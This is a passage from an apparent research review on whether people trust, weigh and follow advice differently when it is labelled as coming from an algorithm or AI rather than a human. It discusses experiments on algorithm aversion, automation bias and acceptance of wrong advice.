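| Forecasts within five percentiles | Expected by people who saw no forecasts | Expected by people who saw that forecaster's record | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 52.9% | 37.5% | about 18% |
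| Another participant | 45.2% | 36.8% | about 14% |

People who had seen the model's record expected 15 points less of it than people who hadn't, while the difference for the human was 8 points. Expectations of the model started higher, so the two ended up almost level. That higher start explains only part of the model's larger drop, because expectations also moved 44% of the way to the truth for the model and only 27% of the way for the human. This supports the researchers' view that people learned more from the model's mistakes.

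The larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, does not show the same imbalance. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. Among people who had seen the relevant forecasts, both figures were about half as large, at 15 and 8. The drop was larger for the model in number of states but about the same in proportion.

The bets are harder to explain than these beliefs. In the last study, people who had seen both records still expected the model to be right slightly more often than the human (43% against 40%), but were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen its record. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human.

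One possible reason is that participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could expect a human to do better over the next ten forecasts than a model with the same record. That expectation was misplaced here because the forecasters got no feedback during those ten rounds, so they had little to learn from.

### The same forecast under two labels

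Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, made a cleaner comparison by labelling the same forecasts as coming from a person or a computer. They found no general preference for human advice. But after a bad forecast, people reduced their use of the computer's advice more than their use of the person's. If they had been using both about equally before the error, they must have ended up using the computer's advice less, which simple averaging would not produce. This is better evidence of a special intolerance for machine error than a larger drop from a higher starting point would be.

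The reaction may also depend on whether the machine replaced a person. In a follow-up experiment in *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), participants made 20 forecasts and got a new adviser after the first ten. They used an automated adviser more at first if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another automated adviser, but less after it gave bad advice. Prahl suggests that having just worked with a fallible human made people more conscious of expecting perfection from a machine. Workplaces often automate jobs that people used to do, so the reaction could be stronger there than in experiments with a single adviser.

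A later label experiment did not find a steeper fall. In *Algorithm aversion?* (2022), 389 people at a German university forecast demand for a product in two countries, with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a colleague. After the first forecast, they learned how large their own error and the adviser's had been. Some received advice that was more accurate than a typical participant's own forecast, some received advice that was about as accurate, and some received advice that was worse. The researchers measured the weight of advice before and after this feedback:

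| Average error in the advice | Colleague, before and after | Algorithm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% (better than participants) | 0.30, then 0.39 | 0.38, then 0.42 |
| 10.7% (about the same) | 0.44, then 0.28 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| 15.1% (worse) | 0.42, then 0.28 | 0.45, then 0.28 |

People reduced their reliance on both advisers by about the same amount when the advice was worst, but only on the colleague when it was about as good as their own forecasts. The second result is weak, because the difference between the two changes in reliance was only just significant (p = 0.050) and an overall test did not show that the label's effect depended on accuracy. But there was no sign in the data that people were harsher on the algorithm.

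Participants had also expected the algorithm to be more accurate. On average, they predicted that its forecasts would be off by 8.5% and the colleague's by 10.9%, although individual answers varied widely. Even if participants were equally tolerant of mistakes from both, these expectations should have made the fall somewhat steeper for the algorithm, but it was not steeper.

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) also found no sign that people gave up on the machine sooner. At the start of an investment game, participants adopted 56% of a human's advice and 57.7% of an algorithm's. By day seven, adoption was 16.3 percentage points higher for the algorithm. Adoption of both later fell, then recovered by day ten to 65% for the algorithm and 58% for the human, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, and the researchers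 note that they may be more comfortable with technology than most people.

### One obvious mistake in ten

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey tested the schema with a human expert in three online experiments between November 2020 and April 2021. Participants decided on loans, judged simulated X-rays or checked containers at a simulated chemical plant. In each experiment, they received the same recommendations, labelled as coming from an "experienced colleague", an AI based on neural networks or a conventional decision-support system that followed fixed rules. They read that their adviser was more than 90% reliable.

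Everyone made ten decisions. For half of the participants, all ten recommendations were correct. For the rest, the seventh was plainly wrong. In the loan task, for instance, the adviser recommended a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts. In the X-ray task, it passed an image as 8% suspicious when 59% of it was. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 at the end:

| Average trust | Human expert | AI | Decision-support system |
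|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (281 people) | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays (268 people) | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical plant (274 people) | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

People trusted the human most in every task and did not clearly distinguish between the AI and the older kind of system. An error lowered trust by about the same amount whichever adviser made it. The drop was significant in two tasks but narrowly missed significance in the loan task, where average trust was 81.48 without an error and 77.71 with one.

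The evidence that people forgive the AI and the human equally is less precise than the evidence that they trust the human more. The published loan figures imply a margin of error of roughly nine points either way on the difference in lost trust, so the AI could have lost several points more than the human without the experiment detecting it. But all three experiments would have had to miss such a difference, so a large one is unlikely.

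The researchers also measured how far people's decisions departed from the recommendations. In the loan task, people departed further if they had seen an error, but the adviser's label made no difference. This measure covered all ten decisions, so it probably includes the seventh, when rejecting the recommendation was right. A better test of forgiveness would use only the three decisions after the error. The researchers excluded participants who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. Some of the most trusting people may therefore be missing from the groups that saw an error.

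Participants' preferences reversed when they imagined being assessed themselves. When asked whether they would want such an adviser alone to judge their own loan application, they rated the human 2.79 out of 7, the AI 3.68 and the decision-support system 3.93. For their own X-rays, they preferred the decision-support system to the human (3.10 against 2.19), but not the AI. When they imagined living near the containers stored at the plant, they preferred the AI to the human (3.30 against 2.35).

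The researchers suggest that people want an experienced colleague when they make their own decisions but an unbiased judge when someone else makes a decision about them. This fits the machine heuristic, since people can think a machine is more objective without thinking it is more competent. Still, every average was below the midpoint of the scale, so participants were reluctant to have any single adviser judge them, although they objected more to the human.

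### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people saw | Steeper fall for the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, last study | 15 forecasts with true results | Yes, in bets |
| Prahl and Van Swol | A bad forecast, under either label | Yes, in use of advice |
| Rieger, Roesler and Manzey | One obvious error in ten recommendations | No |
| *Algorithm aversion?* | Feedback on one forecast | No |

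The type of error may matter. Giving a full loan to an unemployed applicant with heavy debts is an obvious mistake, and it looks incompetent whether a person or a machine makes it. A bad forecast is more ambiguous, because even a good forecaster is sometimes unlucky. People may blame bad luck when the forecast came from a person and a faulty program when it came from a computer. If so, the difference in lost trust between the human and machine labels should be larger for ambiguous errors than for obvious ones. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found that a machine loses more trust for errors on easy tasks, which complicates this prediction but doesn't show whether a person would lose less trust for the same errors.

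The number and timing of errors also differed. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey's participants had read that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, so one mistake in ten barely contradicted that. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a model repeatedly miss the target when they had expected it to be right about half the time. *Algorithm aversion?* suggests that Prahl and Van Swol's participants may have reacted to a sudden break in good advice rather than the bad advice itself. Its own participants made only two forecasts, so they saw no run of good advice that an error could interrupt.

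Seeing one's own mistakes does not seem to explain the disagreement. Everyone in the German experiment saw their own errors and the adviser's, and people may have been more forgiving of the machine because they could see that they did no better. But in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw their own errors beside the model's still avoided the model.

The human's expertise doesn't explain the difference in results either. In 2015 people turned away from the model in favour of an ordinary participant, but in 2022 they were no harsher on the algorithm than on an ordinary colleague. Expertise does help explain why Rieger, Roesler and Manzey found that participants trusted the human more from the start. Because of this, those experiments could not show how people react when a machine falls short of unusually high expectations. They contradict the schema's claim about initial trust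 more directly than its claim about reactions to disappointment.

The result can depend on what researchers measure, even within a single project. The AI company OwnYourAI summarises two studies in which an AI or a human expert made a noticeable error and apologised. People reduced the weight they gave the AI's advice more than the weight they gave the expert's, but their confidence in the two did not show the same difference. Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model perform reduced people's bets on it by more than their loss of confidence could explain. An experiment that measures only trust could therefore miss a difference in what people do. However, the German experiment measured reliance directly and found no steeper fall for the algorithm than for the human.

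### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, ran two experiments on investment advice. In the first, 189 people compared human and algorithmic advisers and favoured the algorithm. In the second, 294 people followed an AI adviser through three rounds. A single error sharply reduced their trust, and an explanation restored it, sometimes above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

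Han and Ko conclude that trust in AI is more sensitive to errors than trust between people. Their second experiment can't establish this, because it varied the AI's accuracy and explanations without comparing the AI with a human. Investors might have reacted just as sharply to a human adviser who lost them money. They might even have been angrier, since *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (2025) argues that people react more emotionally to human errors than to an AI's. But people may keep using advice from an adviser who angers them, so a stronger emotional reaction doesn't show which adviser they would give up on faster.

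People may react differently to a chatbot's mistakes than to those of other machines, because a chatbot gives advice in conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of trust in machines used only fixed formats, such as yes-or-no cues or unchanging written explanations. An open conversation gives people more information about an adviser's competence, which could help them notice when to stop relying on it. But it can also include rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority, which could keep them relying on bad advice. Human advisers can persuade people in the same ways, so a fair test would need to show participants the same conversation under both labels.

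## Do people move their estimates further toward a machine's number?

People who have never seen an adviser fail can judge the adviser only by the label and the advice. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009), Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups identical forecasts of stock prices, each with a predicted price and a range. One group read that the forecasts came from a human expert, and the other that they came from a statistical method. The first group moved their own forecasts further toward the advice.

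A decade later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite in experiments where the human label referred to ordinary participants. They used the judge–advisor task, and participants did not learn how accurate the advice was. In most of the experiments, the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers. Averaging is a very simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to people or to an algorithm.

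| Task (people compared) | Machine label | Human label | Weight of advice: machine, human | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph (202) | "An algorithm ran calculations based on estimates of participants from a past study" | "The average estimate of participants from a past experiment" | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.42 |
| This week's chart position of ten songs (215) | "An algorithm estimated" | "an aggregation of 275 other participants" | 0.37, 0.21 | 0.76 |
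| How much one person would like another (286) | "An algorithm estimated" | "48 people estimated" | 0.38, 0.26 | 0.44 |
| The same photograph, in a university sample (102) | "The output that an algorithm computed as an estimate" | "The estimate of another participant" | 0.50, 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A person's age (671) | "an algorithm, based on estimates of 314 participants" | "a randomly chosen participant from a pool of 314" | 0.34, 0.24 | 0.33 |

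Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The value for songs was calculated from the published test statistic. In the first row, someone who guessed 140 pounds and then saw the advice of 163 would raise their guess by about 10 pounds if the advice was labelled as coming from a machine, and by about 7 if it was labelled as coming from a human.

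The kind of forecast does not seem to explain why Önkal and colleagues found the reverse. Their participants forecast stock prices, and Harvey and De Baets noted that people who extend a series of past values had tended to favour human forecasts until they saw the outcomes. Logg and colleagues also showed participants a series of past values, a graph of each song's earlier chart positions, and those participants still relied more on the algorithm.

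The human adviser's expertise is a more likely reason, since Hou and Jung reversed the result of a single task by replacing a fellow worker with a group of experts. The wording and the date may also matter, because people may picture different things when they read "statistical method" than when they read "algorithm", and their idea of an algorithm may change over the years. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm", 42% described mathematics or a calculation and 26% a step-by-step procedure. They had finished their paper by April 2018, so their participants probably pictured a formula rather than a chatbot.

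Specialists did not expect these results. Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers, most of them recruited through a society for the study of judgment and decision-making, the materials for the matchmaking task in the third row. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it 0.12 less.

### Harder questions

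Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked about 1,500 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds, which ranged from 15 to 5,000. They labelled the advice as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or "the average guess of 5000 other ...". Both labels include the number 5,000, but "trained" sounds more competent than "guess".

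In an experiment with 530 people, each person saw only one label, and the advice was always the correct count. The machine label increased the weight of advice by 0.11, and by another 0.04 on hard photographs. Another 514 people saw both labels, each on five of the ten photographs. For them, the machine label made no clear difference on easy photographs (0.03) but added about 0.07 on hard ones. In a further experiment, the gap between the two labels was also about 0.04 wider on hard photographs.

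Someone looking at thousands of tiny heads may think that other people would find them just as hard to count, but that an algorithm could still do it. That would be an example of the machine heuristic, and here it might well be correct. Difficulty may not have the same effect in other tasks. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought the weight task was and how much they relied on the advice. Bogert and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which people relied less on algorithms as the task became harder.

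### Confidence in oneself

People may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but still prefer their own opinion to the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, using Dietvorst and colleagues' task of ranking a US state by its number of airline passengers. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. The two groups had almost the same confidence in the algorithm, but those who could choose their own answer had more confidence in the human alternative (2.86 against 2.53 on the same scale).

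Unlike most students in Dzindolet and colleagues' coupon experiments, two-thirds of people still preferred the algorithm to themselves. These participants had not answered anything yet, so they had no work of their own to take pride in and had not seen the algorithm disagree with them. The researchers had also praised the algorithm, but not the other participant, as "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts".

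Logg and colleagues also compared 301 Mechanical Turk workers with 70 professionals in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs, in an experiment that dates to 2016, judging by its questions. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, such as the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017. The machine label was "The estimate from an algorithm", and the human label was either another person or the average of forecasters in a tournament.

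The workers gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the typical 30% or so. Being a professional made about twice as much difference (d = 0.60) as the source did (d = 0.29).

The researchers conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate, because the workers made better forecasts than the professionals when the advice was labelled as coming from a machine. But this comparison rests on three events. One of them, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, happened even though the advice put its chance at only 12%, so anyone who started above 12% would have done worse by moving toward the advice.

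### When both advisers are "80% accurate"

In most of these experiments, participants had to guess how good their adviser was. In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues told everyone that the advice was 80% accurate, whichever label it carried. The researchers produced the advice by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants and shifting some of the averages at random. Its expected accuracy was between 73% and 81%. The table shows how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice.

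| Task (participants) | Human label | AI label | Source participants thought better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting (147) | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| City in a photograph (94) | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| A person's income, from census data (98) | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm in online posts (97) | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |

A gap of about six points remained in every task, and it always favoured the source that participants thought was better at that task. In a regression across all four tasks, people were more likely to change an answer if they believed their adviser was the better source (coefficient 0.24 ± 0.06). With this belief included in the model, the AI label itself had a small and uncertain effect (0.16 ± 0.13).

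Participants therefore seem to have kept their own view of the adviser after reading that it was 80% accurate. Perhaps they doubted the figure, as someone who thinks software can't recognise sarcasm has reason to do. The experiment can't show how much the figure narrowed the gaps, because every group saw it.

The explanation based on belief is also less certain than the gaps themselves. When the researchers repeated the painting task with new participants and told them the advice was 65% or 95% accurate, the belief had no consistent effect. Its coefficient was about zero at 65% and −0.22 at 95%, compared with 0.22 at 80%.

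The researchers also recruited 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a patch of skin. This time the advice came from a real AI model that was right in 83% of cases. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers under the AI label and 29.8% under the human label, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a true gap of six points. More experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often, much like the security professionals.

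In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied whether participants saw an accuracy rate. Seeing a high but imperfect rate made people rely more on a human adviser. It increased reliance on an algorithm less, particularly in reporting decisions, where people feel more pressure to justify their judgment to an evaluator. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute this to people penalising algorithms more than humans for errors.

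A simpler possibility is that people expect more of a machine than of a person, as Dzindolet and colleagues' students did. A figure of 85% could then be higher than they expected for a person but lower than they expected for a machine. Stating the accuracy would then increase reliance on the human and reduce reliance on the machine, even if people judged errors from both in the same way.

Accuracy figures can also remove a preference for human advice. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026), people received advice from several human and AI advisers. Human advice influenced them more than AI advice when all the advisers were equally reliable, but this difference disappeared in another study, where the advisers' accuracy varied. The researchers suggest that this was because people had explicit information about each source's accuracy. In both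 studies, people gave more weight to their own information than to any advice.

### Preferring an adviser and using its advice

In two studies, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*) found that people's stated preference for a human or algorithmic adviser did not predict whether or how they used its advice. This may be because preferring a kind of adviser doesn't settle how to respond to a particular number. Someone who prefers algorithms for economic forecasts still has to decide whether, and how far, to move her estimate of 40% when the algorithm gives 70%.

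Logg and colleagues' university experiment had a similar result, though on a very small scale. When they let 52 people choose an adviser, 39 chose the algorithm. Those 39 gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.52, while the 13 who chose the person gave the person's advice a weight of 0.41. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, report a more recent forecasting experiment, the City Manager Game, with 69 participants in a university course. Participants made forecasts for a city, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. They then saw a number from an "enterprise AI" (presented as the city's decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a "human expert" (a professional adviser). The researchers had set all the numbers in advance and calculated the weight of advice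 in two ways:

| Source | All rounds pooled | Averaged by participant |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first in one column and last in the other. The pooled calculation weights each round by the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice, so a round with a distance of 100 counts a hundred times as much as one with a distance of 10. The other column weights every participant equally, and none of its differences was statistically significant.

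Neither column isolates the effect of the label, as Liu and Sinchaisri acknowledge. All participants received advice from the sources in the same order, and each source advised on different tasks. Participants also learned the true outcome after every round, so they had seen how four rounds of AI advice turned out before they reached the human expert.

The game provides better evidence on whether people look at advice at all. In ten later rounds, participants could see the personal AI's number only if they typed a short code before time ran out. Twenty of the 69 never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. Most label experiments show everyone the advice, so they can't detect whether the label affects who asks for it.

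### Pooling the studies

The large meta-analysis that MIT Sloan described is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025). For each decision context, coders rated how capable AI seemed and how much the decision called for personal treatment. The researchers then pooled the results in four groups. In the table, d is positive where people preferred AI and negative where they preferred humans.

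| Decision context | Contexts divided at the median ratings | Original division, without eight outliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, little need for personal treatment | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 | −0.43 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, little need for personal treatment | −0.70 | −0.47 |

Most numerical estimates belong in the top row. The MIT Sloan summary gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples. The preference for AI in that row is small and varies widely between studies. When they divide the contexts at the median, the researchers estimate that 80% of true effects in such studies lie between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new experiment could well find that people prefer humans.

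They also tried replacing capability and personal treatment with ratings of how much logical reasoning and how much emotion the decision involved. No combination that included these ratings predicted when people would prefer AI. This counts against the common idea that people trust machines with logic and humans with feelings, as does Logg and colleagues' finding that participants relied more on an algorithm to predict romantic attraction.

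*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* tested 13 other possible influences, according to its supplement. These included whether the AI was a physical robot, whether the study measured behaviour or attitudes, whether each participant saw one source or both, and how many people in the country used the internet. The researchers did not code whether the human and the AI gave the same advice, and the supplement does not count the studies that held the advice constant.

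Some of the 83 articles it lists held the advice constant, including those by Logg, Hou and Vodrahalli and their colleagues. In others, the two sources gave different advice, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments and Pearson and colleagues' convoy task. Still others concern job interviews, news articles or restaurant robots and involve no advice of this kind. The pooled values therefore reflect whatever else differed between the AI and the humans, not just the label.

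The list omits Önkal and colleagues' stock-forecast study and Bogert and colleagues' crowd study. It also contains nothing published after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the review has very little about how people treat advice from the chatbots they use now.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people in two decades of experiments on consumers, and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). They report that responses depended on the domain and on the label experimenters gave the AI. They also argue that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

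### How much the machine label adds

People would have made most of their movement toward a machine's number even if the label had named a person. In the five comparisons by Logg and colleagues, the weight of advice under the human label was 57% to 71% of the weight under the machine label, a difference of 0.10 to 0.16. With a d of about 0.4, if one picked a person at random from each group, the one who saw the machine label would have relied more on the advice roughly 61 times out of 100, compared with 50 if the label made no difference.

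Other factors change the weight people give to advice by as much as the machine label does, or more. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, a hard photograph increased the weight by 0.15, and the machine label increased it by 0.11. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, the gap between favourable and unfavourable descriptions of the adviser was 0.16. Across Hou and Jung's three human labels, the weight differed by 0.28. When the human is an expert, as in Önkal and colleagues' experiment, the machine label can reduce how far people move their estimates.

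When making numerical estimates, people move further toward a machine's number than toward the same number from their peers. This extra movement is smaller than the movement that the peers' advice produces, so automation bias does not generally exceed ordinary advice-taking. How much of either movement is anchoring is unknown, because these experiments had no group that saw the number without a source.

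The extra movement was not always a mistake either. In the experiment on guessing ages, the best weight for the stranger's guess was the usual 0.50. The best weight for the algorithm's estimate, an average of 314 guesses, was close to 1, because the participant's own guess was only one more among 315. People gave the stranger a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it (by 0.66, against 0.26). By this standard, the experiment shows disuse of the algorithm as well as algorithm appreciation.

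Asking for an estimate first limits the shortcut that defines automation bias, but some people in Bogert and colleagues' experiment may still have begun to leave the counting to the algorithm once they knew its answer was coming. Across all ten photographs, people with the machine label spent slightly less time on their initial estimates than people with the human label, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). There was no such difference on the first photograph, before anyone had seen advice.

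In most of these experiments the advice was good, so people who followed it further usually became more accurate. In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, however, half of the advice was twice the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by 0.11 when it was labelled as coming from the crowd and by about 0.15 when it was labelled as coming from the algorithm, presumably because many of the numbers looked implausible. The machine label therefore had a smaller effect on bad advice, but in the researchers' regression it still increased the weight people gave that advice by about 0.06 on easy photographs and 0.10 on hard ones.

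## Do people accept more wrong answers when a machine is said to give them?

People estimating the size of a crowd could move part of the way toward bad advice, but a recruiter deciding whether to accept an applicant can only follow it or reject it. For decisions like the recruiter's, several experiments have given people a mixture of right and wrong advice labelled as coming from either a machine or a person. These experiments most directly test whether people make more commission errors because a machine gave the advice.

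### Three results that look alike

Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time without advice. They would then agree with a right adviser 70% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time, even if they never saw the advice. Showing them the advice might produce these rates:

| Invented figures | Agree with right advice | Agree with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not shown | 70% | 30% |
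| Human label | 80% | 50% |
| Machine label makes no difference | 80% | 50% |
| Machine label adds harm | 80% | 60% |
| Machine label increases all agreement | 90% | 60% |

Wrong advice does harm in every row where people see it, so only the difference between the labels shows whether it matters that the adviser is called a machine. Researchers also need the results for right advice to tell the last two rows apart, since both have the same 60%. If agreement rises only for wrong advice, people have become worse at telling good advice from bad, but if it rises for right advice too, they are more willing to go along with the adviser.

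How many decisions people get right depends on whether the machine label makes them accept more wrong advice only, or more right advice as well. When a quarter of the advice is wrong, people with the human label decide correctly 72.5% of the time. With the machine label, this falls to 70% if they accept more wrong advice only, but rises to 77.5% if they accept more of both. When half the advice is wrong, people decide correctly 65% of the time with the human label, 60% if the machine label makes them accept more wrong advice only, and 65% if it makes them accept more of both.

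Researchers can easily overlook a general rise in agreement because they usually score decisions as right or wrong. Agreeing more raises the score when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong, so the two effects can cancel out in the average. Researchers can detect the rise by testing whether the label affects scores differently for correct and incorrect advice (an interaction).

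### Wrong advice does harm under either label

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, included a group without advice, so they could measure the harm directly. In Experiment 1a, 370 students played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They had up to 45 seconds to check each of 16 CVs against a list of criteria, which half of the applicants met. Two groups also saw the verdicts of an earlier screening, a quarter of which were wrong. One group read that the verdicts came from Julia Schmid, a new colleague, and the other that they came from AI-Hire, the company's new software. Experiment 1b repeated this with 242 people who worked in human resources.

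| Correct decisions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human-resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

Wrong advice lowered participants' scores by 11 or 12 points, while right advice raised them by only 3 to 5. Right advice was three times as common, so people with advice did about as well overall as people without it.

Physicians also followed a lot of wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis, and two of the eight were wrong. The supposed source was either "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist, or "CHEST-AI", and both were described as performing on a par with experts. Human experts had in fact prepared all the advice.

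Of the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both. The rest must have accepted one, so radiologists followed about 50% of the wrong advice. By the same calculation, the other physicians followed 62%. Some physicians would have made these mistakes unaided, but the experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many.

*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) is often cited on this question, but it did not test the label. In the experiment, 36 participants always agreed with an expert system's wrong advice, while 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and thought the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system. The published summary compares only these two groups and mentions no human adviser, so people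 who skim a colleague's advice might show the same pattern.

Logg and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as showing that people still preferred algorithmic advice after seeing the algorithm err. But participants who barely studied the advice may not have noticed that it was wrong.

### Does the machine label add to the harm?

In the hiring experiment, students followed about 45% of the wrong verdicts attributed to AI-Hire and 38% of those attributed to the colleague. For human-resources employees, the rates were about 45% and 42%. These figures are approximate because they are converted from the odds in the published regressions. The difference among students was significant (p = 0.031), but not after the researchers controlled for attitudes to AI and other personal characteristics. The difference among employees was not significant.

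Cecil and colleagues say the students tended toward algorithm aversion because they decided better with the human label. But the coefficient behind this result applies to trials with wrong advice, where deciding better means rejecting the advice. Students were therefore more willing to accept a wrong verdict from the AI than from the colleague, which is the opposite of aversion. They followed right verdicts at nearly the same rate under both labels, about 74% for the AI and 76% for the colleague. This pattern resembles the invented row in which the machine label adds harm, though the evidence for it is weak.

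Gaube and colleagues found that the label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group of physicians. They did not report the rate of following wrong advice separately for each label, so the 50% and 62% above are averages across both labels.

A third experiment seems to show a much larger effect. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people on Mechanical Turk 18 word puzzles. Each puzzle showed three words, such as "base", "room" and "bowling", and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them ("ball"). Participants answered, received advice and answered again. The advice supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on similar tasks or the consensus of other people who had done the task.

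Half of the advice was wrong. A wrong suggestion fitted only two of the puzzle's three words. For "cross", "rain" and "tie", for example, the wrong suggestion was "hair" and the right answer was "bow". Depending on the puzzle, participants saw the suggestion, saw a probability that their own answer was right, or could buy the advice for ten cents.

People who were told the advice came from an algorithm changed 31% of their answers, compared with 18% for people who were told it came from humans. But the algorithm group finished with fewer correct answers, 66.5% against 79.7%. Bogert and colleagues suggest that the task produced a form of automation bias.

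The groups already differed before they saw any advice. Working backwards from the published counts of changed answers gives these figures:

| Word puzzles | Algorithm label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 59% | 73% |
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 80% |
| Right first answers that people changed to wrong ones | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Wrong first answers that people corrected | 27% | 33% |

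Both groups improved by 7 or 8 points, so the algorithm group's lower final score doesn't show that the label did harm. The difference in revisions is partly due to that group having more wrong first answers, and so more to revise. The researchers still found that people revised more under the algorithm label after controlling for whether the first answer was right.

The third row is more relevant to commission errors. People who saw the algorithm label gave up right answers about twice as often, though the difference was only about three points. They also corrected fewer of their wrong answers. The label may have made them less discerning, but people who are worse at these puzzles would probably show the same pattern, since they are less able to tell whether a suggested word fits.

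It is unclear why the first answers differed so much. Participants had read about the source in the instructions, so those expecting help from an algorithm may have tried less hard from the start. That would be an effect of the label, and it is the kind of shortcut that defines automation bias. Random assignment could also have put better puzzle-solvers in the human-label group, although chance would seldom produce a 14-point gap with this many people. Measuring how long each group spent on their first answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

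Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested advice on public-sector decisions that conflicted with other evidence but was not plainly wrong. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Because participants were shown the contrary evidence, the study comes closer to testing what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias than to testing whether people fail to look for such evidence.

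In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this tendency to adopt advice that fits a stereotype "selective adherence". It did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human expert. Here, whether the advice fit a stereotype mattered more than its supposed source, and an experiment that averaged over all the teachers would have missed this.

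### More agreement with everything, or less

If the machine label made people agree more with both right and wrong advice, the experiments on hiring and X-rays should show an interaction between the label and the accuracy of the advice. Each experiment tested for this interaction in two groups, and none of the four interactions was significant. But all four estimates seem to show slightly more agreement with AI-labelled advice.

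The average of the four estimates, weighted by precision, is an increase in agreement of about three percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly one to six. This is a rough calculation that neither team planned, and it assumes that Gaube and colleagues coded the labels the same way in all their regressions. If the increase is real, it is small compared with the 11 or 12 points by which wrong advice lowered recruiters' performance.

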